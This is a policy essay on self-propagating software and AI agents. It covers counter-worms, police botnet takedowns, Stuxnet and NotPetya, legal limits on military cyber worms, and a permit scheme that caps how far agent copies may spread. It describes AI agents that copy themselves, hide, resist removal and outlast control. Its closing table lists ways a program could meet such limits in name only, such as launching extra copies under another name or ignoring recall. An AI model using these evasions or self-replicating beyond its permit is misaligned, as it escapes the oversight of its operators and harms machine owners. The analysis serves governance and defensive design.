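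BrickerBot did not spread through its victims, because a disabled modem cannot pass on a copy. A ban on self-propagation would therefore not have covered it, although it did more lasting harm to device owners than Wifatch or Hajime. It still matters for a defensive exception because its author, the Janit0r, also thought of himself as a defender. An exception based on good intentions would have let him decide that other people's telephone service was an acceptable loss.

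In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier (2008) objected to all these programs on grounds of consent. He argued that worms appeal to programmers because they replace the dull social problem of negotiating and pleading with people to install patches with an entertaining technical one. He thought this was a terrible idea precisely because it forces the patch on people. One reply is that an infected camera also harms people who never consented to anything, such as the targets of the attacks it joins. That justifies intervention by somebody, but it doesn't establish that an anonymous programmer should be the one to intervene, or should do so with software that copies itself.

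### When a late counter-worm still helps

The best argument for repair worms is speed. A hostile worm spreads exponentially, while a team of administrators repairs machines at a fairly steady rate, so only another worm seems able to keep up. In *WORM vs. WORM*, Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed turning a captured worm into an "anti-worm" that removes the original, and simulated the method on three real worms, CodeRed, Blaster and Slammer, with several ways of spreading.

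The published models treat the contest between a hostile worm and a counter-worm as an epidemic. In a simplified version, there are *N* vulnerable machines, of which the hostile worm has taken over *I*, the counter-worm has taken over *P*, and *S* are still untouched. Both worms search at random at the same speed, and each copy takes over new machines at a rate *b* when nearly all machines are untouched.

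If the counter-worm can only protect untouched machines, both worms grow at the same rate per copy, *bS*/*N*, so the ratio of infected machines (*I*) to protected machines (*P*) stays constant after the counter-worm's release. If the hostile worm has doubled ten times, to 1,024 copies, before the counter-worm starts from one machine, the counter-worm will end up with one machine in 1,025. To save half the machines, it would have to start from 1,024. A late release of this kind of counter-worm therefore protects few machines unless the defender already has many from which to launch it.

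A counter-worm that can also remove the hostile worm does better. Its growth rate per copy is *b*(*N* − *P*)/*N*, which doesn't depend on how many machines the hostile worm holds, so it eventually takes over every vulnerable machine. But it may prevent few infections. With a million vulnerable machines and the same delay of ten doublings, the hostile worm holds more than 90% of the machines 24 doublings after its release. The counter-worm reaches half of them about six doublings later. On average, it shortens each infection to about ten doublings.

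Software that spreads in order to repair helps against a hostile worm like Blaster, which stayed on machines and used them to attack others. It does very little against a worm that encrypts or wipes a disk on arrival, because cleaning the machine afterwards does not bring back the data.

The delay also has to be realistic. Slammer, in January 2003, at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, so ten doublings took less than a minute and a half. Nobody could have captured it, rewritten it, tested the result and released it in that time. Code Red, in 2001, doubled roughly every 37 minutes, so ten doublings would have allowed about six hours. Against the fastest worms, a counter-worm would have to be ready in advance and start by itself, so defenders would have to trust software to decide when to release it.

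The main drawback of a counter-worm is the traffic it adds. If each copy of either worm sends *r* search messages a second, the total is *r*(*I* + *P*), which rises towards *rN* as the two worms spread through the network. A counter-worm that searches at the same rate as the hostile worm therefore relieves none of the congestion, and the network stays congested after the last hostile copy has gone, until the counter-worm's copies stop searching. Networks infected by Welchia experienced similar congestion. An alternative design waits for an infected machine to make contact and then cleans it. This adds no search traffic, but it cannot reach machines before the hostile worm does.

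*Comparing passive and active worm defenses* (Liljenstam and Nicol, 2004) added the layout of the network to these models to compare counter-worms with measures that only block or slow a worm. In *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*, Nicol and Liljenstam proved that active defences can be ranked strictly by how well they fight a worm. They thought that legal and ethical problems had discouraged people from considering such defences for the general Internet, but that a company or government agency might use them immediately on its own network. Weaver, who had been unimpressed by Welchia, was still unimpressed by counter-worms two years after *WORM vs. WORM*, when he and Dan Ellis published *White worms don't work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006).

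### Whether AI worms strengthen the argument

A simple counter-worm is less useful against an AI worm. Blaster relied on one flaw and Welchia on two, so two patches were enough to keep both out. The Toronto worm worked out a separate attack for each machine, so one or two patches would not have stopped it. To follow such a worm everywhere, a counter-worm would probably need its own language model to work out a separate repair for each host.

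Bontchev's conditions would be much harder to meet for a program that composes each repair on arrival. An administrator can test a fixed patch on a few typical machines before allowing it onto the rest, but this kind of program may do something on a later machine that it did on none of the test machines. Its author could send a correction to every copy, but it would be hard to know in advance what needed correcting. Anyone who captured a copy would also have software that is good at entering other people's machines.

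The speed argument is also weaker for AI replicators, because those in experiments have been slow. If the household replicator that Zhou and Freeman expect doubled every three days, ten doublings would take a month, leaving time for ordinary methods. Defenders could also have concentrated on the Toronto worm's hosts with graphics processors, because the copies on other hosts depended on them.

AI could, however, bring back fast worms. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines whether AI might help more people develop "elite exploits", ways into widely used software that give an attacker extensive control without any action by the user. WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017, both used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. In a survey of a small group of experts and forecasters,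 the median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled under the assumption that AI made the ability to develop such exploits widely available.

Worms that destroy data do the most harm when the response is slow, but a late counter-worm also helps least against them, because it cannot restore lost data. A counter-worm would need an exploit as good as the attacker's to enter machines without their owners' permission. Defenders would already be late if they learned of the flaw from the attack, and if they had found it earlier, they could have told the software's maker.

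WannaCry stopped spreading after about seven hours when a researcher registered an Internet address and triggered an accidental kill switch in its code, without any counter-worm. Defenders cannot count on attackers making such a mistake. Giving defenders powerful models before everyone else is more dependable, because it lets them find and repair flaws first. Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought on balance that a four-month head start would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months was long enough.

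### DARPA's autonomous agents

The US government has explored a professional version of Wifatch, whose developers were anonymous. In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS). Its targets were botnets, which are large groups of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. Many owners of these machines do not know they have been hijacked, and DARPA argued that cleaning the machines one organisation at a time was too slow.

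Under the plan, researchers would identify networks that contained hijacked machines and use publicly known flaws to enter those networks without asking the owners. Software agents would then move through each network by themselves, find the botnet's programs and disable them.

DARPA emphasised safety as much as speed. It wanted accurate identification of infected networks, entry that did not disturb the legitimate functions of systems, and agents reliable enough to minimise side effects. It criticised existing methods of active defence as too imprecise and unpredictable. These requirements address most of Bontchev's technical objections, but not the one about control, because he would have allowed a program in only where the owner had invited it.

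DARPA has since completed HACCS, apparently without announcing that its agents had cleaned a real botnet on the open Internet. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence about whether the idea works, because a research agency may hand over its results quietly, and any obstacle may have been legal rather than technical. But anyone who proposes an exception for such agents would have to prove that they are safe, and HACCS does not provide that proof.

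A white paper by the security company ESET uses the term "righteous malware" for code that a government deploys for its own benefit and to the target's detriment. It suggests checking every planned use against the old objections to good viruses before considering anything else. HACCS is a milder case, because the owner of a hijacked machine would usually benefit from the cleaning. The objections still apply, because an agent that crashes a hospital's computer while removing a botnet does as much damage as a hostile one.

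### Repair from a central point

The alternative to a repair worm is a program that stays in one place and sends the repair to each machine. In 2003 this often failed. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) quotes a security official at the Department of Veterans Affairs who called his department's patch management "horrendous". He had ordered the department to install the patch a month before Welchia arrived. Even the Internal Revenue Service, which used automated tools, had not finished patching in time. Automatic updates have since become normal on PCs and phones, but they are much less common on cheap household devices.

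Central updates can also spread mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. The company could at least stop sending the update, whereas a worm with the same fault would have kept spreading from any machines still running.

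Police have also used central repair on strangers' machines. In January 2021 forces from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that had infected more than 1.6 million computers in under a year. Emotet's programs regularly contacted those servers for updates, and the German federal police used these updates to send the infected computers a replacement program that would remove Emotet on 25 April. The replacement did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, and in November 2021 criminals began to rebuild the botnet.

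The removal of PlugX was more limited and more closely supervised. PlugX is a family of spying programs, and one version copied itself between computers on USB drives. Its operators had abandoned a server that the copies still contacted, and in 2023 the French company Sekoia acquired the server's address for $7. French police and Sekoia found that a command built into PlugX would make it delete itself. The FBI tested the command to check that it affected nothing else on the computer, and obtained nine warrants from a court in Pennsylvania. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States and notified their owners through their Internet providers.

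The FBI removed the PlugX worm without releasing another worm. Every command came from one place, so agents could count the machines, stop at any moment and stay within the dates and territory that the court had approved. But deleting the program from a computer does not clean the USB drives that carried it there. Sekoia had considered sending code that would also clean the drives, but this would have meant altering files on people's personal storage.

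Both operations depended on a channel that the attackers had left open. Without such a channel, police can still contact each infected machine directly. The FBI did this in April 2021, when a court in Texas let it remove hackers' access tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in, so owners still had to install Microsoft's patch.

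### Which repairs need a worm on the owner's network

On a network with one owner, speed alone does not justify self-propagation, even though copying from machine to machine can be much faster. Suppose a server with a one-gigabit-per-second connection has to send a 100-megabyte patch to 10,000 machines. The server would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes to send every copy itself. If each machine that has the patch passes it to another in every round, and all connections are equally fast, 14 rounds are enough and take about 11 seconds under ideal conditions.

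A self-spreading patch is fast because the machines that receive it help send it to others. Machines can share this work without the patch choosing its own destinations or breaking in anywhere. Windows PCs can already fetch parts of an update from one another. Software on the receiving machine requests the file and checks Microsoft's signature. This gives the owner most of a worm's speed and a list of the machines that should receive the patch.

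A repair worm has an advantage only for machines that the central system cannot reach. Some may be missing from the owner's records, and others may sit in a part of the network that only a neighbouring machine can contact. An attack may also destroy the management servers, as NotPetya did at the shipping company Maersk in 2017, when it wiped all but one of the servers that controlled access to the company's network. A repair worm would have been little help there, because Maersk's PCs had been wiped too, and a worm cannot run on a machine that no longer starts. In the first two cases, the owner could usually install a relay in each part of the network beforehand.

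There may still be networks where nobody did so, and where waiting for technicians would be riskier than releasing a worm. The hospital's repair worm would qualify if it could not spread beyond the hospital's own machines. That condition is hard to meet because hospitals also contain rented scanners, visitors' laptops and equipment that the manufacturer maintains remotely, and the hospital cannot consent on behalf of all their owners.

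### Which repairs need a worm on strangers' machines

In the Emotet, PlugX and Exchange server cases, police disinfected other people's machines without using a worm. That leaves the situation DARPA designed HACCS for, in which the infected machine sits behind a home or office router, no seized server controls the malware, and the only way in is through another device on the same network. An AI replicator running on televisions could well be in this situation.

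Even then, an Internet provider can block an infected household's harmful traffic or cut off its connection until somebody cleans the device. This is unpopular and slow, and Donelan found that telephone calls, emails and press coverage did little to make people repair their computers. But it changes nothing on the household's devices, and the provider can reverse it in minutes if it has picked the wrong customer.

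A repair worm would be justified on strangers' machines only if blocking had failed and the infection was doing more harm than a faulty repair might do. None of the cases since 2003 clearly met that test. Welchia spread when Microsoft's patch was already available, and Wifatch and Hajime protected many devices only until the next restart or reset. If a case met it, the state would have to authorise the worm for a named infection and a limited time, because the owners' silence cannot count as permission.

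## Military and intelligence exceptions

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have already released software that copies itself onto other people's machines. Two of these programs, Stuxnet and NotPetya, provide the best evidence on whether a government can limit such software after releasing it. Neither used a language model, and both could do only what their programmers had coded. An AI agent that works out its own way into each machine would be harder to limit.

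### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) describes how the worm reached computers that had no network connection and changed the centrifuges' speed. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) adds that it needed human help to get into the plant's system but no further instructions once inside, and calls it arguably the first highly autonomous weapon.

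Nobody could send instructions to the Stuxnet worm inside an isolated plant, so its developers had to write its limits into the code beforehand. Symantec's analysts found several of these limits when they reverse-engineered the worm.

| Limit in Stuxnet | What it restricted | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Target check | The sabotage ran only where the worm found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment | Copying continued on all other machines |
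| Three infections per USB drive | The copy on a drive deleted itself after infecting three computers | Each of those computers could infect more drives, and the worm also spread over local networks |
| Expiry date of 24 June 2012 | Copies stopped spreading after that date | The worm had three years to spread, and the check relied on each computer's own clock |

The target check worked. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran, but there are no confirmed reports of physical damage outside Natanz.

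The limit on USB drives did much less to contain the worm. Suppose that each infected computer passes the worm to one new drive, and each drive infects the three computers its limit allows. The number of new infections then triples each round, and the tenth round alone adds 59,049 computers, although no drive has exceeded its limit. The disconnected cable at Xerox caused a similar problem.

Accounts differ on why Stuxnet spread so far. In 2012 The New York Times reported that American officials blamed a programming error that had let the worm out of Natanz. But each copy recorded the computers it had passed through, and Symantec's analysts used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. If they are right, much of the spread happened on the way to the plant, because the attackers needed somebody to carry the worm inside.

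An older version of Stuxnet spread only through the project files of the plant's control software. Later versions had several more ways to spread, presumably because the older one was not reaching enough machines. A government can therefore start with strict limits and loosen them when an operation stalls, and outsiders will not find out until somebody captures the code.

The expiry date was late, but it was better than none. PlugX, the spying program that the FBI removed from American computers, was still running on machines around the world years after its operators had abandoned one of its servers. Over six months, Sekoia recorded contacts from about 2.5 million Internet addresses in more than 170 countries, though the number of computers was smaller because one computer can use several addresses. Still, intelligence agencies have more reason than armies to leave out an expiry date, because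 a spying program is useful for as long as it keeps running.

### NotPetya

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The worm spread from machine to machine inside each company's network and made the data on them unreadable. It demanded a ransom, but paying could not recover the data.

Because NotPetya first spread through M.E.Doc, its first victims were limited to organisations that did business in Ukraine. But these included multinational companies whose internal networks connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of the world. The American drug company Merck lost about $870 million. The worm also disrupted a hospital system in Pennsylvania, and the Russian oil company Rosneft reported an attack on the day of the outbreak. The White House later called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate".

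NotPetya's code contained one check, for a file with a certain name. If the worm found the file, it left the machine alone, apparently to avoid infecting it twice. Administrators could protect a machine by creating the file themselves, but only one machine at a time. The worm did not check who owned a machine or which country it was in, and nobody could send a message to stop the copies.

Stuxnet did almost nothing on computers it was not meant to attack, while NotPetya did the same damage on every computer it infected. If a program cannot count its own copies, limiting what each copy may do on unintended computers therefore seems more useful than limiting the number of copies.

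An AI agent would make even that limit less dependable. Stuxnet looked for a specific configuration, which its developers could test against real equipment. An agent that must find "the enemy's air defence computers" has to judge what each machine is for. If it reaches 100,000 machines, it will attack ten by mistake if it wrongly accepts one in 10,000 as a target, and a thousand if it wrongly accepts one in 100.

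### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has never applied to cyber weapons. The 2012 version excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The 2023 version excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", a category at least as broad.

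Paul Scharre led the drafting of the 2012 directive. Citing a book by Scharre, Liivoja and Väljataga write that the drafters exempted cyber weapons because they were short of time and the subject was already complicated. They had not concluded that such weapons were safe enough to go without the rules, so the exemption is a poor precedent for a new one.

The directive's rules would suit a self-spreading program fairly well. Most weapons that choose their own targets need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Testing must show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its task within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching it off. If these safeguards fail, a worm may keep spreading because, unlike a drone, it doesn't run out of fuel.

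The 2012 text also barred certain remotely operated or unmanned weapons from choosing targets that no operator had selected if they lost communications. People who want self-spreading cyber weapons often want them because they could keep choosing machines after losing contact.

Other policies do require legal review and approval of cyber operations, though much of the detail is secret. Even without the exemption, the directive would not cover the CIA, because it binds only the Defense Department, as Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out.

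A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed it. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or reduce human judgement over the use of force.

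CSIS proposes treating software that links finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this for software that directs missiles, it would be hard to justify continuing to exempt software that attacks computers.

*Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same memorandum prevents companies from disabling AI models that the armed forces have deployed. This is understandable, because no commander wants a supplier to switch off a system during an operation. But it also means that nobody can count on the supplier to stop a military agent that spreads too far, so the armed forces would need their own off switch.

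### The Senate bill and the UN decision

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Gillibrand, 2026), a US Senate bill, would close much of the gap. It classifies some military uses of AI as "high-consequence", including support for cyber operations that are intended or reasonably likely to have effects outside the Defense Department's own systems. A senior official, at least an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve each such use in writing. The department would first have to complete the appropriate testing and legal review, record the known ways the system can fail and write procedures for switching it off. It would also have to notify Congress 15 days before first using a category of such systems, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

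Under the "reasonably likely" wording, a repair worm that would probably reach a contractor's machines would need approval under this category, but one that stayed on the department's own machines would not. The bill does not mention self-replication or limit the number of copies or hosts. The department notifies Congress about categories, so Congress might hear about the first worm in a category but not about later ones.

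Another part of Gillibrand's bill would ban most weapon systems that choose and engage targets without further input from an operator. Its definition of these systems omits the directive's exemption for cyber capabilities. If government lawyers regarded an offensive worm as a weapon system, it would have to fit one of the bill's exceptions, such as the one for non-lethal force against military equipment, or Congress would have to approve it by name in a joint resolution. A separate clause exempts defensive operations on military networks. The drafters may not have considered worms, and they could resolve the question by adding a sentence that says whether the ban covers them.

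International rules are further off. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

The rules will affect cyber operations only if the experts define a weapon broadly enough to include software. The history of the talks gives little reason to expect such a definition. Liivoja and Väljataga wrote in 2021 that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. Participants in separate UN talks on cyber operations had noted that autonomy might make such operations less predictable, but had not treated autonomy as changing the legal questions.

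### What the law of armed conflict requires

No treaty on armed conflict mentions software that copies itself, but the general rules on attacks apply to software as they do to bombs. Most of these rules appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and may not use weapons whose effects they cannot limit to those targets. A worm like NotPetya, which damages every machine it can reach on networks that civilians use, is clearly hard to reconcile with this rule.

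The legal status of a worm like Stuxnet is less obvious. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding account of the law by international experts, defines a cyber attack as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. By this definition, an idle copy on a civilian's laptop is not an attack on the laptop. Experts disagree about how much loss of function counts as damage, so a copy that slowed a hospital's computers without breaking them would be a borderline case. The rule of distinction therefore limits where copies spread only indirectly, by restricting what they do.

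The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A commander has to judge this before the attack, and so needs some idea of how many copies the software will make and where they will run.

Small mistakes in this estimate can have large effects. If each copy makes *R* further copies on average, then after *g* rounds the total, including the original, is (*R*<sup>*g*+1</sup> − 1)/(*R* − 1). After 20 rounds, there are about 225 copies if *R* = 1.2 and nearly 10,000 if *R* = 1.5. Morris made this kind of mistake when he underestimated how often his worm would find existing copies. Even an accurate total would not be enough to assess the risk, which also depends on whether the copies are in, for example, a barracks or an intensive care unit.

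The law requires reasonable foresight, not certainty. A commander doesn't have to predict each copy's route if there is good evidence that no copy can leave a certain area, such as an enemy military network with no outside connections. But Stuxnet reached Natanz without a network connection, and a worm that can enter an isolated network on a USB drive may be able to leave the same way.

Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be. A commander who has lost contact with a worm cannot cancel the attack. The worm would have to recognise the mistake itself or stop whenever it lost contact, and stopping would remove the main military reason for using it. Attackers must also choose the means that minimise civilian harm, so a commander should not release a worm if operators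 could break into the target directly with less risk to civilians.

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. If a worm's code doesn't change, lawyers can rely on tests of the code that will run. An AI agent may behave differently after ten generations of copying, especially if earlier copies leave notes for later ones, as they did in Anthropic's household-device tests.

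The Defense Department's 2023 directive requires new approval when a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. An agent that devised a new method on each host might need a new review every few minutes under such a rule. Lawyers could instead review a defined range of behaviour, but a safeguard would then have to stop the agent when it left that range.

### Operations outside armed conflict

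Most state cyber operations take place in peacetime, when the rules on attacks do not apply. Haataja explains that their legality then depends mainly on the nature and extent of their effects in other states, and that the thresholds are unclear. Very destructive effects can amount to a use of force, which is generally illegal except in self-defence.

The principle of non-intervention prohibits a state from coercing another state on matters that state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections. The principle may cover the intended operation but not stray copies in third countries, because those copies do not coerce anyone.

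A rule of sovereignty would cover spillover into other countries better, but governments disagree about what sovereignty prohibits. The British government does not accept it as a separate rule for cyber operations. The French government says that unauthorised entry into French systems may violate sovereignty. If a worm left idle copies in both countries, France might regard them as illegal and Britain might not. Whoever released the worm would therefore have to foresee which countries it would reach to know how its legality would be judged.

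Haataja thinks states can usually design offensive programs to be lawful, because they know the expected effects in advance. This is convincing for a program that checks for a narrowly defined target, as Stuxnet did, but much less so for an agent that chooses its own hosts. Haataja accepts that AI makes unintended effects more likely. Automatic "hack-backs", in which software strikes at the apparent source of an attack, are harder still to make lawful. The software would have to work out who was responsible and what response the law allowed, and a wrong answer could escalate the conflict.

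Spying faces the fewest legal limits, because international law does not generally prohibit espionage as such. Domestic law often allows it too. For example, subsection (f) of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) exempts American agencies. Most of these rules may therefore not apply to an intelligence worm that only collects information, however far it spreads.

### NATO researchers' design for a defensive agent

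A NATO research group proposed a much more limited kind of self-copying in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes a scenario in which an agent runs on the computers of a military vehicle or drone. Enemy malware has entered the computers, the enemy is jamming or monitoring the radio link, and no security specialist is on board.

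The agent observes the computer, works out whether something is wrong, plans a response and carries it out. It learns from experience and cooperates with other friendly agents when it can reach them. People can direct it when they are in contact, but the design assumes they often will not be. The agent may delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it runs, subject to rules of engagement.

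Kott and colleagues expect that the agent may sometimes need to move or copy itself to another computer. They would permit this only under exceptional, clearly specified conditions, and only between friendly computers on a friendly network. They argue that the old objections to "good viruses" do not apply, because the receiving machines are authorised and cooperative, and most users' worries do not arise in a military setting.

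An army can mostly settle the question of consent for its own vehicles, because it decides what runs on them and soldiers don't expect to approve each program. But friendly vehicles may belong to different armies. In a NATO operation, a German vehicle might share a network with Dutch and American ones, and each government would have to agree in advance to accept copies of the software from the others.

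The objection about bugs still applies, because a vehicle that cannot receive orders also cannot receive corrections. A faulty agent might pass its fault to every vehicle within range before anyone could intervene. The agent also hides and protects itself, because enemy malware will try to find and destroy it. A program that hides, resists removal and copies itself is close to what advocates of red lines fear most, even if an army installed it for good reasons. The operator would need a dependable method for finding and removing every copy, one that malware on the same computer could not also use.

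Armed forces are planning to use agents on a larger scale. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that a US Army task force has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, with roles including network analysts and analytic support. An agent can analyse a network without copying itself onto it, so armies could get much of the benefit of defensive AI without an exception for self-propagation.

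### Arguments for an exception

The best argument for a military exception is that some operations have to continue without communications. Nobody could have directed Stuxnet remotely inside Natanz, and operators can't control a vehicle while the enemy is jamming its radio. The alternative to an autonomous program may be doing nothing or bombing the target. Anyone who thinks damaging the centrifuges at Natanz was better than bombing the plant has a serious reason to allow programs like Stuxnet.

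Working without communications does not always require copying. An army can install an agent on every vehicle before it leaves base, and each agent can then defend its own machine. Copying helps only if a machine has no agent or malware has destroyed the one it had, so the need for copying is real but much narrower than the need to operate without communications.

Speed is another argument for an exception. Haataja quotes Australia's defence science agency, which hopes that AI will provide defensive measures "at machine speed and scale". On a connected network, though, ordinary updates passed between machines can spread about as fast as a worm. In offensive operations, speed matters less than people often assume. Stuxnet's developers worked on it for years, and the check they built in that time to identify its intended target was the main reason it did so little harm when it spread to other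 machines.

Supporters also appeal to reciprocity, arguing that a state that gives up self-spreading agents may be at a disadvantage if its rivals are building them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that American officials previewed a Pentagon cyber strategy in September 2026 that stressed offensive operations and AI. Other governments will presumably respond.

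A state does not need its own worm to stop someone else's. It needs to repair its own machines and understand how such worms work, which it can learn on an isolated network. Reciprocity therefore supports an exception for research better than one for release. It is also a reason for restraint, because a government that claims a right to leave copies in other countries cannot easily object when those countries do the same.

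In *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Lawfare, 2021), Adams, Aitel, Perkovich and Work assume that states will not give up offensive cyber operations, and ask how states can conduct them with less harm to others. They want operators to test their tools, avoid indiscriminate effects, keep automated spread under control and leave no openings for criminals.

In one spying campaign, Russian operators sent a tampered update to about 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds, but went further into only a small fraction of their networks. Operators linked to China were less selective. In early 2021 they broke into Microsoft Exchange servers and left access tools on thousands of them, which other attackers could also use. The FBI later removed some of these tools.

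Researchers who capture a program can often see whether it contained limits, as Symantec did with Stuxnet, so these principles don't depend on secret promises alone. But this evidence comes after release, and the principles are voluntary, so they would not have stopped NotPetya even though it would have violated them.

### Arguments against an exception

Spillover is the most obvious objection to the exception, and NotPetya is the main evidence for it. Supporters can cite Stuxnet as closer to what a responsible state would build, but it also infected tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, whose owners had to identify and remove it. The harm was small because the target was so unusual, and few military targets depend on equipment as distinctive as the centrifuges at Natanz.

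Once a state releases a program, its enemies can study and reuse it. Criminals began exploiting one of the flaws that Stuxnet had used, which Kaspersky found was still among the most widely exploited in 2016. NotPetya relied partly on an exploit leaked from the National Security Agency. A patch can make a captured exploit useless on updated machines, but someone who captured an AI worm with its weights and harness would have a program that could look for new ways to break in.

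Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warned that states could lose control of these agents. They found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous one, but argued that current technology already supported nearly every step of an attack. They compared losing control of a drone or tank to an industrial accident, because the machine eventually needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, whereas a cyber agent can replicate without them.

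The comparison is useful but slightly overstated. An AI agent still needs electricity and computing power, and the Toronto worm's weaker hosts depended on those with graphics processors. Supply is a smaller problem for software than for tanks because the victims provide what the software needs.

Dubber and Lazar also describe how an exception could lead to escalation. States already threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies to put pressure on their enemies, so military agents would probably target them too. A state might build a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the Internet. Such a system could especially appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

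A dead hand system would have to treat silence as evidence of an attack. The Xerox worm treated silence the same way when somebody disconnected a cable, and it made a few unnecessary copies. A dead hand that mistook a damaged undersea cable for an attack could strike a country that had done nothing.

Even without an automatic retaliation system, a government that finds a foreign program in its power grid cannot easily tell whether the program is spying, preparing an attack or there by accident. Self-propagation makes this harder to judge, because the program may have spread there without its operators' knowledge.

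The remaining objection is that a national security exemption could be used so widely that the rule would have little effect. Participants raised this at the Athens Roundtable in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports the concern that governments and AI companies would evade a red line by citing national security and claiming that superficial human oversight was enough. Participants also warned that inspectors would struggle to tell whether a person had really reviewed a system's decision or was only "rubber-stamping" it. For a worm, human oversight might consist of one person approving its release, with no human approval of anything it does afterward.

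The concern is a prediction, and The Future Society notes that not all participants agreed on every point, but experience with existing rules supports it. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 kept the cyber exemption, and the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security systems. Governments are also among the few organisations with both a motive to release self-spreading AI and the resources to make it work, so exempting them removes much of what the rule was supposed to cover.

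A narrower exception, such as one for copying between an army's own vehicles, would avoid most of these problems. A general exception for national security would not, because each government decides for itself what its security requires, so the exception would have covered both Stuxnet and NotPetya.

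## How a permitted exception could be specified

An exception for "defence" or "national security" depends on purpose, which an inspector cannot determine by examining a computer. A workable exception would depend on facts the inspector can find, such as which machine a copy is on, when it must stop and how many copying steps separate it from the original. In 2026, several research groups published ways of stating such facts while studying how one AI agent can hand part of its job to another without giving away more authority than it has. Most of them had office software in mind, but their methods could also apply to self-copying software, because a copy is an agent created by another agent.

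Suppose a company wants a repair agent to copy itself across the company's network and install an urgent patch. The company has enrolled 10,000 machines by storing a cryptographic key on each, which lets the machine prove its identity. Before the release, somebody signs a permit, a file stating what the agent and its copies may do.

### The conditions in a permit

The table sets out one possible permit, with illustrative numbers.

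| Condition | The repair agent's permit | Failure it prevents | How a program could comply in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The head of IT signs for one version of the program and one launch | Nobody answers for the copies | An agent approves its own copies' requests |
| Permitted hosts | The 10,000 enrolled machines, listed by key | Copies reach strangers' machines | A permitted name leads to a different machine |
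| Copy budget (most copies in total) | Each copy may make three more, for at most 121 in all | Copies pile up and jam the network | The agent starts extra copies under another name |
| Generation limit (most copying steps from the original) | Four | Long chains drift away from the version that people tested | A copy launches a new "original" |
| Lifetime | Every copy stops at 6 a.m. on Sunday | Forgotten copies run for years | A copy schedules a task for Monday |
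| Permitted actions | Install the patch, restart the machine, report the result | A repair program reads private files | One of the permitted actions is running any command |
| Inheritance | Every copy carries the same permit, unaltered | Later copies drop the limits | The copy carries the permit, but its harness ignores it |
| Recall | Every copy stops within 15 minutes of a stop order | Nobody can halt a mistake | The original stops and its copies keep running |

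Authorisation has to cover the operator's permission to release the program and the owner's permission to put it on each machine. Here the company gives both, so this case is easy. The signature should also authorise only one launch. Otherwise the head of IT could start the original 100 times and end up with 12,100 copies.

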